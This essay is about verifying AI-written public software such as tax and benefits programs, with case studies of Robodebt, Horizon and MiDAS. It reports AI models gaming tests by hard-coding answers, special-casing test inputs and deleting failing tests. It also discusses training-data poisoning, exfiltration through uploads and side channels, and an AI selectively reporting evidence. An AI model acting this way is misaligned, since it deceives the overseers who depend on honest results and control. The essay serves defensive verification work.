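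A second program is still useful if the tax office treats disagreement as a warning instead of taking a vote. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and switched the signals to red whenever they disagreed. The tax office could hold a return for a person to examine whenever two programs gave different figures, although errors common to both programs would go undetected, as they do in differential testing.

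### Passing tests without doing the task

Developers often train models to write code by rewarding them when the code passes tests. The reward is the same whether the code does the task or merely passes the tests. AI companies and outside evaluators have documented models writing expected answers into a program, adding special rules for test cases, and editing or deleting tests that fail. De Moura says Anthropic's C compiler also contains fixed values chosen to satisfy its tests. He gives no examples, and as head of the Lean project he has an interest in promoting proof as the remedy.

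The crudest way to cheat on a test collection of 51 tax returns would be to store all the answers in the tax program. The program would get a perfect score but be useless for any other return. An office can catch this by keeping some returns secret and running the program on them only after the model has finished. It should replace the secret returns regularly, because every failure report gives the model some information about them.

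As de Moura argues, a model cannot game a proof with a table of stored answers, because a proof covers every input. But it can still exploit a weak specification. In *Guardians of the Agents*, Meijer imagines a user who asks an agent to delete two text files. The specification requires only that neither file exist afterwards, so the agent can satisfy it by deleting every text file on the computer. Meijer's remedy is a *frame condition*, which requires everything else to stay as it was. A tax office imposes much the same condition when it proves that its old and new programs agree wherever the law has not changed.

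Tests can also reject correct code. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 programmers examine 1,699 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models try to fix real faults in open-source software and the projects' own tests are used to check the results. The programmers flagged 61% of the problems as having tests that might reject a valid solution. That figure is probably an overestimate, because three people examined each problem and OpenAI used the most severe of their ratings. Still, a test written for one solution often checks for details that aren't in the problem description.

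A wrong test is especially harmful when a model keeps repairing its code until every test passes. If the expected answers contain the halving error, code that follows the worksheet correctly will fail, and the model can make it pass only by making it wrong. The office should therefore let the model report that a test contradicts the instructions, and a person should compare the two before anyone changes the test or the instructions.

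### Thompson's compiler

Even if a reviewer reads every line of a program, the program that actually runs may be different. Ken Thompson, who helped to create the Unix operating system, explained how in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his 1984 Turing Award lecture. He described an attack on the compiler:

1. The attacker changes the source code of a compiler so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it secretly adds a second password known to the attacker.
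2. The attacker adds another change so that, whenever the compiler compiles its own source code, it puts both changes into the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this source code once, installs the result, and removes both changes from the source.

Anyone who now reads the source code of the compiler and the password program will find nothing wrong, but the installed compiler still adds the secret password and inserts the code that does this into every new version of itself. Thompson concluded that reading source code cannot protect people who run it through tools they have no reason to trust.

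Programmers have since found several partial answers. With *reproducible builds*, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same file. A tax office can compile its program on two separately managed computers and compare the files, which would reveal if an intruder had tampered with one of the computers. But if both computers use the same bad compiler, both files will contain the same secret password.

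David A. Wheeler developed a method called *diverse double-compiling* to test the compiler itself. Suppose an office suspects compiler A but has its source code. It compiles that source with an unrelated compiler, B. The new compiler should behave like A, though its file will differ because B produced it. The office then uses this new compiler to compile A's source again. The result should match, bit for bit, the file that A produces when it compiles its own source. A mismatch means either somebody has tampered with A or the build is not fully reproducible. The test can miss the attack only if B contains the same trick.

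Another approach is to have a small checker examine the result of each compilation. The office then has to trust the checker and the computer it runs on, but not the much larger compiler.

A language model raises a similar problem because nobody can tell from reading its weights whether someone has tampered with them. De Moura warns that an attacker who corrupted a model's training data could plant subtle weaknesses in everything the model wrote. Those weaknesses would be visible in the source code, unlike Thompson's trick, but a reviewer might miss one among 100,000 lines. Comparing two models' code is also a weaker test than comparing two compilers. Two models that nobody has tampered with will still write different code for the same task, so a difference does not reveal an attack.

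### Who should do what

An office can use language models for most of this work without relying on a single model. It has to assign different models to tasks where a misreading in one would hide a misreading in another.

| Task | Who does it | What people must read |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A lawyer and a programmer, perhaps from a model's draft | All of it, beside the law |
| Code | A language model that cannot change the specification or tests | Parts that no proof covers, such as file handling and settings |
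| Tests | Other staff, with a model from another company, working from the law | The expected answers, and every later change to them |
| Proof | Any model, including the one that wrote the code | The theorem, its definitions and its assumptions |
| Checking and building | The office's own proof checkers and computers | Reports of failures and mismatched files |
| Approval | A named official who did none of the other work | Open disagreements, and a list of what nobody has tested or proved |

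The same model can write both the code and the proof, because the office relies on the proof checker, not the proof's author. Miranda (2026) points out in *Asking the Right Question* that people can then skip the proof, however long, and read only the statement, definitions and assumptions.

Tests need more separation, because no checker can verify that an expected answer follows the law. Using a model from another company helps only a little, since models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge tends to overrate less accurate models, because it marks an answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. People should therefore work out at least some of the expected answers themselves. Fifty answers at half an hour each would take 25 hours, and the office could choose them to cover the exceptions that seem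 most likely to be misread.

The people and models writing the code should not have access to the work of those writing the tests, or vice versa. Knight and Leveson's students had to email their questions about the specification, and if a question revealed a general flaw, everyone received the answer. An office could do the same, so that the coding model and the testers both receive corrections without being shown how the other side interpreted the rule.

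Reviewers also have to check more than the program's code. *VibeGuard* describes a leak involving Claude Code in which every line of application code was correct, but the settings that determined which files went into the published package were wrong. A proof about a tax calculation would not catch this kind of mistake, so someone should read those settings before each release.

This arrangement would probably expose the halving error, because a tester working through the official worksheet would get a different cap from the program's. The office would then hold the release until a lawyer had decided which figure was right.

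## Failures of public software and who answers for them

Delaying a release for a lawyer's opinion helps only if the office follows that opinion. In 2014, Australian government lawyers advised that the central method of a planned welfare debt scheme, now known as Robodebt, did not fit the law. The government launched the scheme anyway. Inquiries, courts and regulators have since examined Robodebt and comparable failures in Britain, Michigan and the Netherlands in enough detail to show where each went wrong and whether better verification would have prevented it.

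### Robodebt: a correct program for an unlawful rule

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. According to LSJ, a legal magazine, Robodebt used the tax office's figure for a person's annual income, spread it evenly over the fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had declared.

Suppose a student with no earnings receives a benefit of $550 a fortnight for half the year, then leaves it for a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight. She earns $26,000 over the year, so averaging treats her as earning $1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, the program calculates that she was entitled to only $100 a fortnight and was overpaid $450. Over 13 fortnights, that adds up to a debt of $5,850, although she owes nothing.

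The department asked recipients to explain such discrepancies, and those who could not find payslips from years earlier could owe a debt calculated from averaged income. This shifted the burden of proof from the department to recipients.

*Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for a royal commission, estimates that Australia's Robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost $752 million, often through private debt collectors. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Prime Minister of Australia's statement on the findings, counts more than 500,000 victims and quotes the commission's conclusion that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal".

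The specification required programmers to average annual income, and they did. A proof that the code matched the specification would have succeeded, because the error was in how the law had been interpreted. A lawyer comparing the specification with the statute would have found the error, as the government's own lawyers did. A metamorphic test could also have found it by changing what the student earned after leaving the benefit and checking that her earlier entitlement stayed the same. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the commission, adds that averaging contradicted policies that governments had developed since the 1980s.

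The department then ignored chances to correct the mistake. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging during the scheme. The department did not appeal these decisions, and the tribunal did not publish them, so each one helped only the person who had brought the case. Counting how often tribunals overturned the program's decisions would have revealed the pattern.

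According to a summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone in November 2019. It reduced the existing ones to zero in 2020. The New Daily (2023) puts the 2020 settlement with victims at $1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation.

Holding individuals responsible took longer. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) describes a sealed chapter in which the commission referred several people for civil or criminal action without publishing their names. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct.

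### Horizon: false accounts used as evidence

The Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in 1999. When Horizon recorded more money than a branch held, the Post Office told the person running the branch to make up the difference. It prosecuted many of these people for theft or fraud. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* puts the number of people wrongly prosecuted at around 1,000.

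One of Horizon's faults violated a simple specification, that every transfer should appear exactly once in the accounts. In 2015, a Scottish branch transferred £8,000 in cash, but Horizon recorded the transfer four times, which left the branch £24,000 short on paper. Trying to prove that the software met this specification would have exposed the fault before it reached a branch. Testers could also have looked for the fault by pressing the same key several times.

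In December 2019 the High Court's *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd (No 6: Horizon Issues)* (2019) settled a long dispute over whether such faults could explain the shortfalls. Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020) reports that the court found Horizon was "not remotely robust" between 2000 and 2010 and only slightly more robust in the next five years.

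The failure therefore began in the code, where better verification would have helped a great deal. But Fujitsu's staff could also change a branch's accounts remotely without the postmaster knowing, and no proof about the program would cover entries made by hand. The Post Office then had postmasters convicted on the basis of accounting errors. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, found that senior people at the Post Office knew of bugs but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", as quoted in Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025). He also found that the scandal may have led to more than 13 suicides.

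Parliament overturned about 900 Horizon convictions in 2024. The UK government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) reports payments of about £1,666 million to more than 13,300 claimants. Most of that, £1,026 million, went through the scheme for people who had repaid false shortfalls, not the schemes for overturned convictions.

The government has paid this compensation while Fujitsu's share remains unsettled. LBC's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reports that a parliamentary committee complained that Fujitsu had not said how much it would contribute or when. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) recommends a permanent public body to run compensation schemes for people wronged by public bodies, so that the government does not have to create a new scheme after each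 scandal.

### MiDAS: treating silence as fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system compared claims with employers' records and often spread a worker's earnings evenly across a quarter, which created false discrepancies, as Robodebt did.

MiDAS then sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire about the discrepancy. Some questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking. If nobody replied within ten days, MiDAS could find the person guilty of fraud without an official looking at the case. The person then owed the overpayment plus a penalty of four times that amount, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 became a bill for $5,000 before interest. The agency collected the money by taking tax refunds and part of people's wages.

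The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015:

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some involvement by staff | 22,589 | 44% |

These total about 44,000 false findings. The agency refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that people could sue the state for damages when it took their property without due process, and the state settled for $20 million.

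Fraud requires intent, and a missing reply is not evidence of intent. The specification left out the intent requirement, so software proven to meet it would still have produced the false findings. A lawyer could have caught the omission by reading the specification beside the statute. A tester could have compared the findings for two people with identical records, one of whom never received the questionnaire. The findings should have been the same, because failing to receive a letter is not fraud.

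### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Parents in the Netherlands can claim a childcare allowance but must pay part of the cost themselves. For years, the tax administration made parents repay a whole year's allowance if they could not document their full contribution. A parent who received €10,000 and could prove only €900 of a €1,000 contribution might have to repay all €10,000. The administration also stopped payments to groups of parents because it suspected fraud at their childcare agencies.

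From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a learned model to choose which applications its staff should examine. The model gave each application a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff who received a high-scoring application did not see the reason for its score. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the administration's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and the next year it fined the administration €2.75 million.

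A parliamentary committee concluded in its 2020 report *Unprecedented Injustice* that the administration, parliament and the courts had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned in January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000, a total of at least €1.2 billion.

A learned component selected people partly by nationality. Testers could have detected this by changing only the nationality on an application and checking whether the score changed. The repayment rule caused greater financial harm, and it applied to parents regardless of how the administration had selected them.

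Legal review might not have caught that error. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the strict reading until October 2019, when it decided that the law allowed smaller repayments. A careful lawyer checking a program in 2018 would have found court decisions that supported it. She could still have reported that a small gap in the paperwork led to a huge debt and asked a minister whether parliament intended that.

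Among the four cases, only Horizon began with code that clearly failed to do what its designers intended.

### What a person needs to contest a decision

Because reviewers will miss some errors, the people affected need a way to find and correct them. Someone disputing the cap on her state tax deduction, for example, would need four things:

| What she needs | For a separate filer with a cap of $12,500 | A case in which it was missing |
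|---|---|---|
| Reasons tied to the law | The provision, her modified income of $300,000 and each step of the calculation | Robodebt's letters did not explain how averaging had produced the discrepancy |
| A record of inputs and version | The income figures, who supplied them, and the release of the program that used them | Former users of Capture, an earlier Post Office system, no longer have their records |
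| Access to the source code | The function for the cap, with its tests and known faults | Postmasters could not see Fujitsu's records of known errors |
| A person who can change the result | An official who can correct the income or the code and recalculate | Many people accused through MiDAS had no official examine their case first |

A written program can produce the first two automatically by recording, for each calculation, the values it used and the lines of code that produced them. The office also has to keep old versions of the program, because rerunning a 2025 return on the 2027 version would not show how the office reached its original figure.

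The need for lasting records is clearest with Capture, software that some Post Office branches used between 1992 and 2000. In 2024, investigators found a "reasonable likelihood" that it had caused false shortfalls. Flinders reports in *UK government risks 'perpetuating' Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals* that former users have to appeal through the commission that reviews possible miscarriages of justice. James Arbuthnot, a member of the House of Lords, objects that nobody can expect them to have kept documents for more than 25 years. The office that runs a program should therefore keep the records, since it decides when to replace the software.

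Publishing source code lets other people check it on behalf of claimants, few of whom will read it themselves. Catala's designers found the missing exception for overseas families because the French simulator's code was public, and the correction helped every such family who used the simulator. The office can publish the code without revealing passwords or personal data. Fraud models are harder to publish, since revealing exactly what triggers a check may help people avoid it.

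In Michigan, staff took part in more than 22,000 of the fraud findings, and 44% of those were still wrong, so human involvement needs a careful definition. An official who only confirms what the screen shows adds little protection. Officials need the evidence behind the result, enough time to examine it, and the authority to reach a different result.

### When a court presumes that the computer was right

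In criminal cases in England and Wales, courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence otherwise. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption, describes its history. From 1984, anyone relying on a computer record had to show that the computer was operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission recommended repealing that requirement in 1997, and the presumption replaced it in 2000, just after post offices began using Horizon.

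A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution must then prove that it worked. But a postmaster usually knew only that her figures did not balance, while the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence about bugs.

Restoring the old requirement to show that the computer was working might not be enough. In 1998, when that rule was still in force, a court convicted Patricia Owen, a Capture user, of stealing £6,000. Her case has gone to the Court of Appeal, and no court has yet found that Capture caused her shortfall. If Capture did cause it, the rule failed to protect her.

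The government's proposed reform would cover evidence that software generates, such as the output of accounting programs and automated fraud detectors. It would exclude evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. The boundary is awkward because the reform would also exclude breathalyser readings, although a breathalyser uses software to calculate its result.

Reformers disagree about what should come next. Computer Weekly reports that BCS, the professional body for computing, considers the presumption increasingly unfit for purpose. Stephen Mason, a former lawyer who has campaigned on the issue for years, wants a regularly updated code of practice for judges and lawyers. The judge in the Horizon trial has warned that the presumption has no simple replacement. The call for evidence closed in April 2025, and the UK government promised to publish a summary of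 responses "in due course".

*Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, an opinion piece published in Solicitors Journal later in 2025, argues that reform is urgent, citing the cover-up of a bug in the courts' software that had caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or hidden from view.

A prosecutor who relied on a tax program could reasonably be required to disclose the version used, the faults known at the time and the tests it had passed. An office that had verified the program properly would already have records of all three. A formal proof would also be useful evidence, but only if its theorem covered the disputed figure.

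### Rights to explanation and human review in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. Tax and benefits offices usually rely on such a law. The article applies to any automated processing of personal data, so it would cover a hand-written program such as Robodebt's as well as a neural network.

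The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled on two questions that matter for public software:

- **When a score counts as a decision.** SCHUFA, a German company, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts. The court held in 2023 that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant credit. On the same reasoning, a benefits office could not avoid Article 22 simply by having an official sign whatever a program recommends.
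- **What an explanation must contain.** In 2025 the court considered a woman in Austria whom a phone company had refused a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to know which of her data the company had used and how. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

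Written programs are well suited to giving the explanations that the second ruling requires. For the separate filer with an income of $300,000, an office could run the program again at $280,000 and tell her that her cap would have been $15,500 instead of $12,500. The explanation is reliable because the same code produced both figures. If an explanation would reveal trade secrets, the court said, the company must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

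France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2018 that an administration may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the administration's control and approval. The official responsible must also be able to explain in detail how the algorithm works. A tax program that cannot revise its own rules can meet both requirements even if a language model wrote it, as long as someone in the office understands it.

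### Does the AI Act cover a program that an AI system wrote?

The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on *high-risk* systems. These include AI that public bodies use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. They also include AI that helps courts interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. Calculating income tax is not on the list. Those who build high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system, keep logs, allow effective human oversight and test for accuracy. These duties were due to apply in August 2026 but now apply from 2 December 2027.

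They apply only if the software is an AI system, which Article 3 of the Act defines as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Under Recital 12, the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". Robodebt's rules came entirely from people, so the Act would probably not have applied to it, or to Horizon. Of the four cases, only the Dutch risk model clearly meets the definition.

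A fixed benefits program written by a language model is harder to classify. The argument for including it depends on the word "solely". The model generated the conditions in the code, and some of them may be misinterpretations, so people did not define every rule.

The argument for excluding the finished program is that it does not infer anything. It applies the same instructions to every claim, and the language model is no longer involved. The same code written by hand would be ordinary software, and the claimant could not tell the difference. The rules also come from a legislature, and if officials have read and approved each one, it seems reasonable to say that people defined them.

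The European Commission published guidelines on the definition in February 2025. They exclude basic data processing, in which software follows fixed instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage of its life. They also divide that life into a building phase and a use phase, and do not require a feature of AI to be present in both. This wording favours including the benefits program, because a learned model helped build it. However, the guidelines were written with machine-learned systems in mind and do not discuss ordinary code written by a model. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

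The guidelines create a second puzzle for law written as code, because they treat some *logic-based* systems (those that draw conclusions from knowledge people have encoded) as AI. The Prolog version of the British Nationality Act might therefore qualify as AI, while a chain of Python conditions that gave the same answers might not.

A better test would be where the rules came from. A program that translates a published statute, and that officials have checked against it, should probably fall outside the Act. A program extracted from a model trained on past fraud cases should fall inside, because its rules come from patterns in data about people, even if they are printed as readable code. Otherwise the Dutch administration could have escaped the duties by converting its risk model into a list of conditions. A program that nobody has compared with the law is the most doubtful case, and the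 office using it would be wise to follow the high-risk duties anyway.

### How governments have used AI to write code

Governments have started to use AI for programming, but they have published little about using it for tax and benefits calculations. The UK's Government Digital Service ran a trial of AI coding assistants from November 2024 to February 2025, with more than 1,000 staff across about 50 public bodies. Participants estimated that they saved 56 minutes a day. They used only 15% of the generated code without editing it. The trial did not test how the assistants affected the accuracy of the resulting software.

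For *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), researchers at Georgetown University and Nava, a company that builds public benefits software, asked language models to interpret American benefits rules and turn them into code. The rules covered food assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The researchers concluded that the models could speed up the work, but that people who knew the policies still needed to check it.

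The most ambitious plan was for the US Social Security Administration. Wired reported in March 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team, wanted to move the agency's systems out of COBOL, a programming language from 1959, within months. Doing it that fast would probably require generative AI. The agency had more than 60 million lines of COBOL in 2016, and an earlier plan had allowed about five years to modernise its main systems.

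The agency could check new software by comparing the payments it calculates with those from the old software. Where they differed, someone with authority over the benefit would have to decide which was correct before the agency changed anyone's payment.

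## Is software development the main bottleneck for AI safety?

The Social Security Administration's COBOL is an extreme case of a common problem. Governments and companies depend on old software that they can hardly change. Some researchers think this problem also limits what people can do to make advanced AI safe. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Society depends on software that is insecure and takes years to build or replace.
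2. People who plan for advanced AI expect this to continue, so they dismiss defences and safeguards that would need a lot of new, reliable software.
3. AI could make correct software cheap and quick to produce.
4. Increasing the capacity to produce correct software is therefore central to AI safety.

The conclusion also assumes that software is the main thing the missing safeguards lack. If two rival states considered monitoring each other's AI data centres, for example, each would worry that the monitoring software might leak its secrets. A proof that the software doesn't leak them could reduce that worry, but both states would still have to want the agreement.

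### Drexler's version

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, makes the argument in *Breaking Software Bottlenecks*, which he wrote when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was new. He says software development is slow and expensive, and the results are often unreliable and hard to fix. Securing software against human hackers already seems unlikely, let alone AI. People who expect these problems to last cannot take seriously any plan that depends on deploying complex new systems quickly. Drexler thinks they therefore overlook military and economic options that could bring rivals' interests closer together.

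Drexler wants AI to write programs together with proofs, because code written the way people write it has bugs, security holes and occasional sabotage. A proof checker either accepts or rejects each attempt, so developers can train a model by trial and error, much as they trained models to play Go. A bad attempt wastes computing time but does no harm, and each accepted proof becomes training data for a better model.

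His forecast about proofs has held up well. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the leading models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof, and programming-language researchers now routinely formalise their results. Before that, proof took too much effort for most uses. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) lists successes including an Internet router and an authorisation system at Amazon's cloud business, but found that industry still made little use of such methods.

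Drexler knows that somebody has to write the specifications, and he estimates how much work this would leave for people:

| Kind of software | What people would have to specify | Drexler's estimate of the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Any software | That it doesn't crash, hang or let intruders in | Approximately nil |
| A replacement for an existing system | What users need from the old system | Potentially small and informal |
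| Something new | Which of many possible behaviours they want | Exploring and choosing options with help from AI |

The estimate for replacements seems too low for public software, because an undocumented quirk in a benefits system may determine somebody's pension. Drexler reasons that a replacement doesn't have to reproduce an old system's quirks exactly, since users welcome moderate changes such as smoother scrolling.

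Drexler also writes that formal methods can make AI-generated code "absolutely trustworthy", though he qualifies this claim in his footnotes. A proof assumes that the hardware works as designed. An attack called RowHammer breaks that assumption by reading one part of a memory chip so often that data in a neighbouring part changes. Somebody could also tamper with a chip during manufacture.

### Chlipala's version

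Adam Chlipala thinks people should stop treating finished code as valuable. He expects rewriting a large codebase to eventually cost about as much as a software subscription does today, perhaps after a few years of work on the tools. An organisation would then keep its specifications and regenerate all its code whenever something changed. If researchers discovered a new way for programs to leak secrets, a tax office could add one requirement to its specifications and regenerate all its code to comply.

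Chlipala points out that programmers have faced a similar change before. In 1962 a conference report mentioned the idea that managers could now do their own programming, because a new technology, the compiler, let people write in languages such as COBOL instead of machine instructions. Programmers still write code, but few of them look at the machine instructions any more. He expects today's source code to become a by-product in the same way.

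To explain how good a specification would have to be, he imagines a government that splits every software project between two bitter competitors. One writes the specification, and the other may deliver any program that satisfies it. The first contractor has to write defensively, because the second will exploit every gap.

One of Chlipala's examples is a vending machine that should dispense a product if it is in stock and a customer presses its button and inserts "payment equal to the cost". Since the requirement covers only exact payment, the hostile contractor could build a machine that takes $2 for a $1.50 drink and dispenses nothing. Chlipala's main complaint about such requirements is that English is ambiguous, so an AI system can misread them innocently or maliciously. He wants specifications in formal logic instead, which would remove the ambiguity, but a formula that mentioned only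 exact payment would leave the same gap.

Chlipala doubts that AI will ever produce finished systems fully automatically from English. Whenever people have to check a translation from English into something more precise, the process slows down. A reader replied that language models could do the checking too, less reliably than a proof checker but on a much wider range of questions. Chlipala accepted this for software that isn't critical to security, where an occasional bug may be tolerable.

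Chlipala's plan would let a tax office regenerate its program cheaply every year, but only after its lawyers had settled what that year's changes to the law meant.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Supporters of the argument often move between three claims, and evidence for one may say little about the others.

| Claim | What would make it true | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
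| Bad software is a major risk | Attackers with AI find flaws faster than owners repair them | Little, though better code helps only once owners install it |
| Verified software would contain AI systems | People can state the important limits precisely and enforce them on real machines | An AI system may do harm through channels it is allowed to use |
| Written programs could replace AI systems | Programs match AI models at the tasks people want done | Some tasks may have no short program, and competitors may keep using models |

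The claim about risk has the strongest support. *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026), by the American research organisation RAND, describes an "acute risk" from ageing software, faster AI and growing dependence on connected systems. RAND consulted more than two dozen experts from universities, industry and government. It says that AI is shortening the time attackers need, but that defenders can use the same systems to find and repair flaws. It wants experts to meet in cycles of four to six weeks and give the operators of critical systems concrete guidance.

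Repaired code still has to be installed, and *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* lists reasons why owners may not install it. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates software updates for medical devices, some companies fear lawsuits, and equipment may have to work with another supplier's older products. Some operators have to keep a system running even if attackers are already inside it. Even if an AI system repaired a hospital scanner's code in a minute, these delays would remain, while attackers can act without anyone's approval.

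### Keeping an AI system inside limits

Proofs about software could restrict an AI system without anyone proving anything about the AI system itself. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests building networks that provably stop an AI agent from uploading more than a set amount of data. It also proposes verified barriers between agents that share computers, and audit logs that are provably complete.

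A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If verified equipment limited uploads from the building to one gigabyte a day, copying the whole model out would take 1,000 days, leaving plenty of time for somebody to notice. But the limit would not stop a message containing a stolen password or instructions for an accomplice, because either fits into a few hundred bytes.

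Drexler wants to limit what an AI system can send as well as how much. In his example, a system searches sensitive personal records for signs of a threat. It may read all of them, but it can act only by passing specific evidence to a reporting program, which provably follows the privacy rules. He would build this on *object capabilities*, a design in which a program can use a file or connection only if it has received explicit permission for it. The seL4 operating system core, which researchers verified in 2009, already enforces such permissions between programs.

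This would prevent many leaks, but people would first have to write precise privacy rules. The AI system could also mislead its readers by choosing which permitted evidence to report. Drexler notes that seL4 keeps one program's data secret from another only if the processor reveals nothing through timing. If a secret changes how long a calculation takes, another program could work out the secret by measuring the delay. Engineers call such leaks *side channels*.

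Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, would let an AI system affect the world only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets a human specification. He expects AI to become extremely good at writing proofs before it becomes powerful enough to defeat this arrangement. But he thinks a sufficiently superintelligent system could probably escape through side channels, so he treats proof as one of several layers of defence.

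Because a proof can't show that the specification is right, Dougherty values verification mainly for dull but important work, such as securing SSH, a protocol that administrators use to control computers remotely. Many plans for controlling AI systems assume that SSH is secure. Hardening SSH and the electricity grid would be useful whatever AI does, and could slow down an AI system that tried to seize control.

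### Can anyone prove that an AI system is safe?

Some researchers want guarantees about what an AI system does in the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes an approach with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are safe, and a verifier that checks whether the AI system's behaviour satisfies the specification in that model.

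The best-known criticism comes from Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has long worked in software testing and maintains Hypothesis, a tool that about a million programmers use to check properties of their code on random inputs. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he says that he likes formal verification and wants it to be part of a broad range of work, but that the promises in many papers are far too ambitious.

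He argues that nobody can usefully verify the weights of a modern model. Even a small language model has a few billion weights, far more than verification tools can handle, and proofs that treat its floating-point numbers as exact may not apply to the real model. Few people in this dispute disagree. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2023 manifesto for provably safe systems with Tegmark, grants that direct proofs are unlikely to be practical for transformers. Dougherty calls the idea a nonstarter. He cites work from 2024 in which the computation needed for a proof about a toy model grew almost with the cube of the model's width. At that rate, verifying a model 100 times as wide would take nearly a million times as much computation.

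The main disagreement is about the world model. Hatfield-Dodds says that a proof based on one only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather people ask directly what could go wrong and why they think it won't.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, by Andrew Dickson, develops this objection. Structural engineers also use models of the world to estimate how much load a bridge can bear. Dickson says the guaranteed-safe approach would go far beyond this by adding a formal definition of safety and expecting very strong guarantees. He argues that nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology. The social world is even harder to model, since no equation describes how thousands of people will react to a piece of advice.

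Omohundro replied that particle physics and general relativity give a complete account of everyday matter, and that every branch of engineering has its own formal models and design rules. Other readers objected that engineers get their working models largely from experiments, and that nobody has worked out from fundamental physics alone how water freezes under pressure. Even if Omohundro is right about the laws, knowing them is not enough to predict what a new drug will do in a human body, because the calculation is far too large.

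A commenter gave a more damaging example from ordinary computing. Suppose we want to prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in some old database server elsewhere on the internet. Even if the program sends only normal requests, an unlucky sequence of them could do damage. The proof would need an exact description of every system the program might reach. Proving that attackers can't make our own program misbehave is much easier, because we have its code.

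This example suggests that proof can help most with the behavior of software that an organization controls. A tax office could prove that no outside message changes its stored returns, because it controls the software that stores them. It could not prove that an AI assistant's advice would never hurt a taxpayer, because that depends on what each taxpayer believes and does.

### The argument over DNA machines

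Tegmark and Omohundro's manifesto discussed machines that make DNA to order, which somebody might use to build a dangerous virus. Hatfield-Dodds understood them to want a formal proof that each sequence was safe for humans. He said this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology and require quantum chemistry far beyond the state of the art.

Omohundro answered that they had meant something simpler. A board of biosafety experts would draw up a list of safe sequences, and a verified *gatekeeper*, a program standing between the AI system and the machine, would refuse anything not on the list. The specification is then very short:

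make(*x*) is allowed only if *x* is on the approved list

Engineers could plausibly prove this about a machine's software. The board would then have to make the difficult judgement, much as an official in a disability program has to judge a claimant's pain. Scientists often order sequences that nobody has made before, so the board would have to work quickly as well as carefully. The gatekeeper would also need physical protection, because an intruder with a screwdriver might bypass it.

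Omohundro draws a stronger conclusion than the example supports. He says a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, because powerful AI will find every weakness. That may be a good reason to prove as much as possible, but it does not show that a system with a proof is safe, since a powerful attacker would look for weaknesses the proof doesn't cover.

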